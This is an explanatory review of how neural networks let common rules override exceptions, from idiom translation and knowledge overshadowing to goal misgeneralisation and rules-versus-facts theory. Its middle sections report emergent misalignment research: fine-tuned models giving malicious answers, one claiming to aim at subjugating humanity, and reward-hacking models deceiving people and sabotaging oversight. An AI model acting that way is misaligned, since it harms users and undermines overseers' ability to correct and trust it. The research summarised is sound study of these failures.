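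The evidence on recent language models comes from *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), which had models judge translations instead of producing them. In the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, barely distinguished literal from idiomatic translations. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models strongly favoured literal translations. The 32-billion-parameter model favoured idiomatic ones in most languages, but still leaned towards literal ones in Arabic and Greek. Only the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 reliably marked down literal translations.

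The Qwen models seem to pass through a stage of excessive literalness as they get larger. But they are separate models of different sizes, not one model at different points in its training, and the Gemma family did not show the initial indifference. The study also does not show how often current models produce literal translations themselves, because a model that judges idioms badly may still translate them well, or the reverse.

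### Common facts that displace rare ones

Language models make a similar error with facts. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian version of a dish nearly always made with beef, and the model lists beef among the ingredients. It has followed the common association between the dish and beef and ignored the vegetarian requirement. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this "knowledge overshadowing".

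The researchers also detected this problem by removing a condition from the prompt, here the word "vegetarian", and comparing the model's probabilities for the next words with and without it. If the probabilities hardly change, something else in the prompt is overshadowing the condition, and the answer will probably be wrong. The researchers could therefore predict many errors before the model had written anything. The comparison can also help correct the answer, by favouring words that become more likely when the condition is present.

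*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) went on to measure what makes such errors more common. It found that their rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of how much more popular the dominant knowledge is than the rarer knowledge. For popularity, the law has the form

error rate ≈ a + b × log(popularity of the common knowledge ÷ popularity of the rare knowledge)

where *a* and *b* are constants. If raising the ratio from 2 to 20 added ten percentage points to the error rate, raising it from 20 to 200 would add another ten. The error rate rose in the same way with the length of the knowledge and with the size of the model. Such a law can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

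If the law is right, more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because collecting ten times as many recipes would leave the ratio of beef to vegetarian ones unchanged. Larger models would make it worse, whereas among the Qwen models the largest judged idioms best. The study also found that as popularity and length increased, the models generalised better but also made more errors. It attributes this to models overgeneralising popular knowledge and suppressing the rest. That resembles the single-network account of "goed", but the mechanism may not be the same.

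Models can also rely on common knowledge even when their input contradicts it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added a leg to pictures of birds and mammals and asked five models to count the legs. On average, they were right 2.12% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models mostly answered from memory instead of inspecting the picture. Poor visual perception may have contributed, since the models did slightly worse on birds, whose legs are thin.

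The effect is far from universal. When *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) changed the usual colour of objects in clear pictures, the models reported the altered colour 64 to 79% of the time. Much of the difference may arise because colour is easier to recognise in a picture than the number of legs. Both experiments presented the exception in the question rather than in the training data, so they test whether a model uses new evidence, not whether it remembers an exception from training.

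### Is the data set to blame?

One might object that a shortcut is a fault of the data set, not the learner. The stars and moons support this objection because, as Geirhos and his colleagues acknowledged, nothing in the training pictures indicated that the intended rule was shape and not position. The network learned a correct description of the pictures it was given. The repainted photographs also support the objection, since new data were enough to make a network go by shape instead of texture.

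Geirhos and colleagues argued that a shortcut requires both an opportunity in the data and a learner that tends to use it. The pictures of stars and moons did not force the network to rely on position. A convolutional network, which detects the same features everywhere in a picture, could not have used that shortcut. The usual training objective also gives a network little incentive to use further evidence once a simple cue works, and the usual training methods tend to produce simple solutions. Collecting more data does not remove the opportunities either, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

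This reply is partly convincing, but the designer still bears much of the responsibility when the data contain no counterexample. The objection is much weaker when the data contain the exceptions. Hupkes and her colleagues trained all three networks on the same exceptions, yet at the lowest frequency only the convolutional network learned any of them, so the difference must come from the networks themselves.

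Even there, the proportions in the data mattered, since raising the exceptions from 0.01% to 0.5% nearly eliminated the errors. A designer who knows about an exception can often fix the problem by adding more examples of it. That was easy in a language with four planted exceptions, but is much harder with photographs or ordinary text, where the designer may learn of an exception only after the program gets it wrong.

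## 2022 to 2026: goals and dispositions that spread beyond the training task

An image classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels pictures. A program that acts in an environment can similarly learn the wrong goal and use its other skills to pursue it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Language models show a related effect. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, usually narrower dataset), some behave differently on subjects the new data never mentioned.

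### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

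When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It could not have learned from the training levels which goal was right, because "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. Similarly, "add -ed to every verb" and "add -ed except to listed verbs" give the same result for every regular verb.

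An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

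"Get to the end" only roughly describes what the agent had learned, because its two parts had learned different regularities, neither of them the intended one. One part chose actions and the other estimated how much reward was coming. The estimate was highest beside the wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and his colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

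Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failures, and doing so more often helped further. This approach was less effective in a similar experiment, in which an agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers varied the cheese's position only within an area in the top right corner, and the agent kept using position as a guide until that area was quite large. Exceptions in the training data seem to help less if they are all close to the usual case.

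Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy, for designers who have no such levels to train on. Their program used unrewarded play in 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate goals, and a person chose between them. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method belongs to the company that tested it and still requires access to the new environment.

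### "What's 6?"

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you need" and "always ask something first".

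Shah and colleagues say that a system has misgeneralised its goal if it could still do the intended task in the new setting but instead does something else well. This excludes an agent that breaks down. A "goal" here is a description of the system's behaviour, and the system need not represent it internally or want anything.

In another of their examples, the training data did contain evidence for the intended goal. An agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested it on 200-step games. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after all the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included long stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

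### Insecure code

The best-known case in language models is an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is now known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and trained further copies on secure code as a control. Another model scored the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

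| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also got worse after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself accounts for some of their decline. In the GPT models, the flaws in the code caused the decline.

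The broad effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the intentions of whoever supplied it, and not only on the flaws in the code.

The effect also occurs outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, again with 6,000 questions for each. Every data set caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

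Models could become broadly misaligned without bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned even though each reward was only a single number. But most of the training data in these studies was artificial. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had shown slight signs of it beforehand or became slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

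### The explanation by character

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker because its initial training includes text by and about all sorts of people. Later training makes it respond as one of these speakers, a helpful assistant, by default. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write as a malicious or subversive character, and this also changes its answers on other subjects.

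A simple calculation shows why a few thousand examples could be enough to change which character the model writes as. Suppose the odds are a million to one that it is writing as the helpful assistant, and that a malicious character is three times as likely as the assistant to produce each piece of flawed code. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by three, so after 13 examples the two are about even (3¹³ is roughly 1.6 million). If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, the helpful assistant is just as likely as the malicious character to supply it, so the odds don't change. Networks do not literally perform this calculation, and real examples are not independent, but the calculation fits the results of Betley's control.

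Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a separately trained network to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then compared the strength of each feature before and after fine-tuning. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. The name is an interpretation, since a feature for harmful language in general could also respond to those quotations.

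### When a behaviour stays put

Some learned behaviours appear only in the context in which the model learned them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to find out what decides this. They trained two models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They did so under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all. They then calculated

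narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − its average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and 30% elsewhere would have a narrowness of 60 points.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no system prompt, which they took to represent its default persona. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower learned behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under some of the more unusual prompts hardly spread.

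Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to give its default answers under a "playful" prompt, then taught it the new behaviours under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Making the playful answers resemble those of another character also reduced narrowness, but usually by less. The distance therefore seems to affect narrowness but does not fully explain it.

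### A straight line between domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how strongly a behaviour spreads from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, for example, and measured the share of unsafe answers both on medicine and on do-it-yourself jobs. Plotted as ordinary percentages, such points lie on a curve. They fall close to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

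probit(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training domain)

Here is what the equation gives with α = −1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only to show how it works.

| Unsafe answers in training domain | Probit | Predicted probit in new domain | Unsafe answers in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 50% |

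For all 14 pairs of domains plotted together, a single line explained at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings. The lines predicted less well for a model left out of the calculation, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice.

If the line is fixed, adjusting the usual training settings will not make the behaviour narrower. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduces the spread mainly because the model also learns less in the training domain. Updating only three of the model's layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when the last three were. Limiting the updates in this way made no difference to flattery, which spread to new domains almost as if the model had been trained on them.

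### Respectable data, extreme answers

Someone who read the training data in any of these experiments would probably have noticed something odd. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data that would be harder to object to. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic, factually defensible answers that leaned right or left. The models' views on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment then shifted in the same direction, and so did even their everyday preferences, such as those about food.

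When the researchers asked open questions seeking opinions of various groups of people, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time. A model trained on a conservative listener's taste in music did so 51% of the time, and the original GPT-4.1 never did. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary data, but it was weaker when the economics answers had a chatty, assistant-like tone.

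Not all of these results fit the idea that a model acquires one consistent ideology. A model trained on deliberately balanced answers also moved to the right of the original. On leading questions designed to draw out hard-left views, the right-leaning model's answers were rated almost as extreme (0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1) as the left-leaning model's (0.37), while the original model's were rated 0.11. Some of the change may therefore be a general loss of restraint.

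### Owls and acacia trees

In the experiments on code and economics, the link between the behaviours must have come from the model's earlier training, which outsiders cannot inspect. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links themselves. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees, and trained a model on these mixed with ordinary web text. The model showed neither preference at this stage. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers naming the owl as its favourite animal, and it began to name the acacia as its favourite tree.

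The experiments used three invented characters and two models. Documents described each character as having two traits, and the models were trained to show only one of them. The second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers from models that had read the documents, and never in models that had not. Some of these second traits were sinister. One model was trained only to show an interest in quantum mechanics and then said that it aimed to subjugate humanity, because the documents had described a character with both traits.

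The link was fairly specific. Training on a related trait that was not in the documents, such as a fondness for cats or an interest in chemistry, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of answers. But links could form a chain. When one set of documents paired traits A and B, and another described a different character with B and C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers. No document mentioned A and C together, so reading the documents one at a time would not have revealed the danger.

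### A character, or just a resemblance?

The main alternative to the persona account is the simpler explanation that fine-tuning changes the model's response to the training questions and, to a lesser degree, to any question that the model represents in a similar way. The behaviour would then spread through similarity between questions, without a persona, much as a network can produce "goed" because "go" shares sounds with regular verbs.

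Several findings support this view. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways for the training questions and the test questions. The activity a question produced before fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. Costa and Vicente cite a study by Li and colleagues in which a question's distance from the centre of the training data predicted harmful answers. The relationship with distance was different when a model was told to act as an evil character, which is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model generally "evil".

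Zhao and colleagues' results fit either account. They use "persona" to mean the model's average internal state after a given prompt, so their finding could just mean that behaviour spreads between similar contexts. If the default lies near the middle of the contexts they tested, a prompt far from the default will also be far from most of the other prompts.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, offer more direct support for the idea that models learn a character. They trained two small models on the same kinds of questions, with answers that were either merely incorrect or written in an "evil" voice. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect ones, which caused almost none. But the evil answers already contain the malice that the test measures, so they should cause more misalignment under any explanation. The near-zero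 result for incorrect answers also differs from what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so the effect may depend on the model.

The results with invented characters are harder to explain with the simpler account. The only link between owls and acacia trees is that the documents mentioned both, and fondness for cats had little effect even though it is more similar to fondness for owls. But these results don't require a character to explain them. In the chains, no single character had both A and C, so the model may just have linked traits that it had read about together.

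There is also evidence that misaligned models lack a stable character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about moral views while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Its answers in any one role also became less consistent. Training on secure code had much of the same effect, so this instability is only partly a sign of misalignment.

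A loose version of the persona account fits best. On this account, models link behaviours that tend to go together in text, so training on one makes the others more likely. Similarity of subject matter cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of insecure code had a different effect when the user had a good reason to want it. The spread is also too uneven, and the resulting behaviour too unstable, for one villainous persona to be producing all the answers.

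### Predicting side effects before training

A developer would ideally know about such effects before paying for the training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that needs only the data and the untrained model. They used data sets that appeared harmless but gave models a preference for something the text never seemed to mention, such as pandas. Their program runs each training example through the model, records the internal state at the last word and averages the results into a list of numbers *h*. While the model answers a test question, the program adds a multiple of *h* to its internal state *a*:

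new state = *a* + α*h*

The share of answers that now name the panda is the predicted effect of training.

| Model and preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, panda | – | 23.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

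The method took less than a third of the computing time of actual training on Qwen3-14B. It usually predicted the direction of the change correctly, but it badly underestimated two of the effects, and it predicted that the preference for New York City would rise when it almost vanished. *From Data to Behavior* also reports the best result from a range of values of α. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, a developer could not choose α this way before training the model. The developer would also have to know which preferences to ask about, because nothing in the data suggests pandas.

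Prompting gives a similar warning, though it shows the direction of an effect better than its size. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into GPT-4.1's instructions instead of fine-tuning it, its views moved in the same direction as fine-tuning had moved them, but much less. Hahm and colleagues brought out the hidden second trait in about half of answers just by telling the model to display the first.

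### Reversing and preventing the spread

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to realign a model they had trained on insecure code. Tagade and colleagues compared four kinds of harmless data on a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art. Correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general-knowledge questions and practice in recognising its own writing each reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. The harmless data therefore did not have to contradict what the model had learned, whereas children who say "goed" seem to need evidence that the past tense is "went".

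Prevention is less reliable. When Tagade and colleagues trained a Qwen model on correct medical or financial advice before training it on risky financial advice, it became more misaligned than it did without the earlier training. Training the model to recognise its own writing was the only preparation that never substantially increased misalignment.

Another approach is to tell the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, and leave this instruction out afterwards. The instruction creates an unusual context in which bad behaviour is expected, much as a security class does for insecure code. The behaviour can return if a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead penalised changes to how the model answers in a reference context, such as its default one. In reinforcement learning, this reduced cheating on tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every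 prompt they evaluated, and kept the gains in accuracy.

Hahm and colleagues also prevented a hidden trait from emerging by training the model to unlearn it beforehand. This works only if the developer already knows which trait to remove, and in these experiments the model showed no sign of the trait until the later fine-tuning.

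## 2026: mathematical models of rules competing with exceptions

With real verbs and idioms, it is hard to tell why a network overrides an exception, because frequency, spelling and meaning all vary at once. Three papers from 2026 use much simpler tasks, in which the researchers choose the rule and which examples break it. One trains small networks to draw a curve, and the other two derive a learner's errors from equations.

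Woojae Kim, Mark Pitt and Jay Myung made an earlier attempt in *How do PDP models learn quasiregularity?*, published in *Psychological Review* in 2013. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the approach behind the 1986 past-tense network. Reading researchers have also simulated how people learn words with irregular pronunciations. According to *Bringing the Reading Sciences Into the Classroom*, the results suggest that exceptions cause small distortions in a learner's memory that keep the exceptions separate from regular words.

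### Smooth patterns first

Other research has found that neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns first, a preference called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one. For simple curves, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the bias in image classifiers too.

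Cao, Fang and colleagues proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) that the training of very large networks splits into separate components, each learned at its own speed. A rule that covers most inputs is usually smoother than a few exceptions to it, so one might expect a network to learn the rule first and the exceptions afterwards. Its errors on the exceptions would then fall steadily, without the early period in which some children correctly say "went" before they start saying "goed".

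### A sine curve with a shifted interval

In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) found a less orderly sequence. The network had to learn a curve from the same 256 example points throughout training. The rule was that the correct output for an input *x* between 0 and 1 was sin(2π*x*). The exceptions, about 15% of the examples, were inputs between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct output was 0.8 higher. Sabatelli repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

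An error on an exception could go in any direction, so Sabatelli measured how close the network was to the rule:

exception offset = average of (network's output − sin(2π*x*)) in the middle of the exceptional interval

An offset of 0 means that the network is following the rule there, and an offset of 0.8 means that its output is correct. At *x* = 0.625, for example, the rule gives −0.71 and the correct answer is 0.09. An output of −0.31 has an offset of 0.4, halfway between the rule and the correct answer.

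Early in training, the offset reached about 0.65. It then fell to 0.43, while the network's error on regular inputs kept shrinking, and finally recovered towards 0.8. The exceptions had therefore moved towards the rule and back again without any change in the data. To compare such relapses, Sabatelli defined

depth of regression = offset before the fall − lowest offset after it

which is 0.22 in this case. Sabatelli then varied the share of exceptions. When they made up 2.5% of the data, or about six examples, the depth was around 0.5. At 40% it was almost zero. Even the rarest exceptions had an offset above 0.5 before the relapse, so they were not simply slow to improve. The networks that learned an artificial language with planted exceptions also applied the rule most often to the rarest ones.

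The relapse also depended on the rule. Sabatelli kept the exceptional interval and the shift of 0.8 but tried three other curves as the rule. Two produced a clear relapse, and with one of them the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. With the third, 4(*x* − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4π*x*), the relapse had a depth of only 0.005. Sabatelli did not identify which property of a curve explains the difference.

### Early success by luck

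The amount of relapse may depend on the network's initial outputs, which are usually close to zero. In the middle of the exceptional interval, the sine curve averages −0.70, so an output of zero has an offset of 0.70 before any training. On the curve with almost no relapse, the rule averages 0.48 in the same place, so an output of zero has an offset of −0.48 and is further from the exceptions than the rule is.

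A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a relapse. Suppose that the network starts at zero and learns the rule and the shift as two separate components, the rule at speed 1 and the shift at speed 0.1. After time *t*, the offsets are

sine curve: 0.70e^(−*t*) + 0.8(1 − e^(−0.1*t*))

third alternative curve: −0.48e^(−*t*) + 0.8(1 − e^(−0.1*t*))

| Time | Offset, sine curve | Offset, third alternative curve |
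|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The network steadily learns both components in both cases, but only the sine curve shows a relapse. The relapse is deeper when the network learns the shift more slowly, with a depth of 0.13 at a speed of 0.5, 0.47 at 0.1 and 0.66 at 0.01. Rare exceptions should be slow to learn because each training step averages the errors on all the examples, so a few exceptions have little influence. The calculation reproduces the relapse, its dependence on rarity and its near absence from one curve.

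Sabatelli's network improved a little on the exceptions at first, and its squared error on them fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 before rising again. But much of its early success may have been luck, because the untrained network already started close to the exceptions. The closest parallel in English is "hit" rather than "went". A child who leaves every verb unmarked gets the past tense of "hit" right, may say "hitted" after learning to add -ed, and later returns to "hit". Shifting the interval down by 0.8 instead of up would test this explanation, because an untrained network would then start far from the exceptions and should not get them right early on.

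### A shortcut that fails at the start

Transformers that continue number sequences show a related effect of frequency. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which each number after the third is the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20. (The sums start again from zero at 127.) From the fifth number on, a shortcut gives the same result by doubling the previous number and subtracting the one four places before the new number. For example, 2 × 11 − 2 = 20. The shortcut cannot produce the fourth number, because it would need a number before the first.

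The models readily learned this shortcut but had trouble learning the original rule. Other rules had shortcuts that were unavailable for longer at the start of each sequence. When a shortcut was unavailable for the first five or seven predictions, the models learned it before the original rule. When it was unavailable for the first nine or thirteen, they learned the original rule directly.

Chen and colleagues also suppressed a shortcut by weighting errors on the first prediction forty times as heavily, though this slowed learning at later positions. The extra weight resembles high token frequency because it makes the same exception matter more. In Sabatelli's experiment, by contrast, a higher share of exceptions meant more distinct points in the interval, which is closer to type frequency.

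### Rules and facts

All the exceptions on Sabatelli's curve have the same shift, so a network can learn them as a second, smaller rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) prevents this by using exceptions with no pattern. In the model, each input is a long list of random numbers and each label is +1 or −1. The rule is to multiply each number by a hidden weight, add up the results and take the sign of the total. A share ε of the training examples, called facts, get their labels from a coin toss instead. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

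The researchers judge the learner by two errors:

memorisation error = share of the facts in the training data that it labels wrongly

generalisation error = share of new inputs to which it gives a different label from the rule

Half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance, so a learner that knew the rule perfectly and nothing else would overregularise the other half. Its generalisation error would be 0% and its memorisation error 50%. Older studies with the same kind of data treated the coin tosses as mistakes that a good learner should ignore. Here the learner has to reproduce them, as English speakers have to reproduce "went".

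Training minimises the learner's errors on the training labels plus a penalty λ on large weights, which is "regularisation" in the statistical sense. With almost no penalty, a flexible learner fits every label, including the coin tosses, which can distort its answers to new inputs. A stronger penalty reduces the distortion, because fitting a label that contradicts the surrounding pattern takes large weights. But the learner then treats the facts as noise and gets some of them wrong.

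How severe the trade-off is depends on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel learner answers by comparing an input with all its training examples, and is equivalent to an extremely wide network in which only the last layer learns. For the inputs in this model, a simple kernel can stand in for many others:

similarity = *L*ρ + *M*ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs, and *L* and *M* are the strengths of the linear and nonlinear parts. Two different lists of 10,000 random numbers have an overlap of about 0.01, so ρ² is only about 0.0001. An input's overlap with itself is 1. The linear part lets thousands of slightly similar examples add up to evidence for the rule. The nonlinear part hardly matters until a training example comes up again, so it works like a separate memory for each example.

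This memory can absorb odd labels that would otherwise distort the rule, which makes some of the penalty unnecessary. If the learner minimises squared errors, the penalty that gives the lowest generalisation error is

λ = *L* × (π ÷ (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − *M*

or practically zero if this is negative. Take a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Its kernel has *L* = 0.25 and *M* ≈ 0.09. If 10% of the labels are facts, the expression in brackets is 0.94, so the best penalty is 0.25 × 0.94 − 0.09, or about 0.14. As this is above zero, the learner that is best at the rule gets some of the facts wrong.

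The trade-off disappears when *M* is exactly large enough to make the penalty unnecessary:

| Kernel, with 10% facts | Best penalty for the rule | Facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* below 0.94*L* | Above zero | Some lost | As good as this method allows |
| *M* equal to 0.94*L* | Practically zero | All kept | As good as this method allows |
| *M* above 0.94*L* | Practically zero | All kept | Worse |

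The right balance depends on the share of facts but not on the amount of training data. With 20% facts, *M* would have to be 1.45*L*, so no single kernel is ideal for every proportion of exceptions. The trade-off doesn't disappear completely under the hinge loss, another common measure of error, which ignores answers that are right by a sufficient margin.

Even the best of these learners can learn the rule poorly. In one case with 10% facts and about two rule-following examples for every number in the input list, the lowest generalisation error with squared errors was 20.8%, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1%. More data widens this gap, because a kernel learner that minimises squared errors eventually needs about four times as much data to halve its error, while an ideal learner of the rule needs twice as much.

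Farné and colleagues also tested networks whose earlier layers learn. They used 6,144 photographs, in which cats were labelled +1, dogs −1, and 1,228 cars at random. After training each network, they froze all but the last layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. With a random, untrained representation, the network lost many of the car labels at the penalty that was best for cats and dogs. A trained two-layer network did better on both tasks but still lost some car labels. A trained four-layer network kept every car label at the penalty that was best for cats and dogs.

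This is encouraging, but the cars made the problem easier. A network can distinguish cars from cats, so it could have processed the exceptions separately. The sound of "go" doesn't mark it as an exception in this way. The rule for cats and dogs also gives no correct answer for a car, so mislabelling a car isn't really overregularisation.

### One exception in a ranking

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied how a learner handles an exception to a ranking. Suppose nine teams, A to I, are ranked, and the learner knows only that each team beats the next. It should infer that A beats C. The researchers then add one exception, that F beats D, even though D beats E and E beats F. The learner has to memorise this loop and still infer that C, ranked just above it, beats G, ranked just below it.

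Such loops occur in poker, where one starting hand can be likely to beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. When Cheng and Lippl sampled sets of hands containing a loop, the pairs outside it usually followed the ranking, so it is reasonable to expect a learner to keep using the ranking for those pairs.

They proved that a kernel learner predicts the result by combining a ranking with a memory of individual pairs:

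score for a new pair = *r*₁ − *r*₂

score for a trained pair = *w* × label + (1 − *w*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the ranks it has inferred for the two teams, and the label is +1 if the first team won and −1 if it lost. A positive score predicts a win for the first team. The weight on memory is

*w* = *g* ÷ (*g* + 1/*c*)

The conjunctivity *g* measures how much the learner represents a pair as a single unit rather than two separate teams. A learner with *g* = 0 has only a ranking and cannot store the exception, while one with *g* = 1 has only memorised results and cannot predict new ones. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has a conjunctivity of about 0.15. The effective parameter *c* is larger when the penalty on large weights is weaker.

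Suppose that the learner has memorised a win, but its ranks favour the other team by 0.5. With *g* = 0.15, the result depends on the penalty:

| *c* | *w* | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−0.5) = 0.40 | Exception kept |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 × 1 + 0.77 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.15 | Exception overridden |

The table holds the rank difference constant to show how the formula works. In the full model, the ranks also change with *g*, *c* and the exception itself. As the penalty gets stronger, the learner still correctly predicts that F beats D, but it begins to get the ordinary results inside the loop wrong, predicting that E beats D and F beats E.

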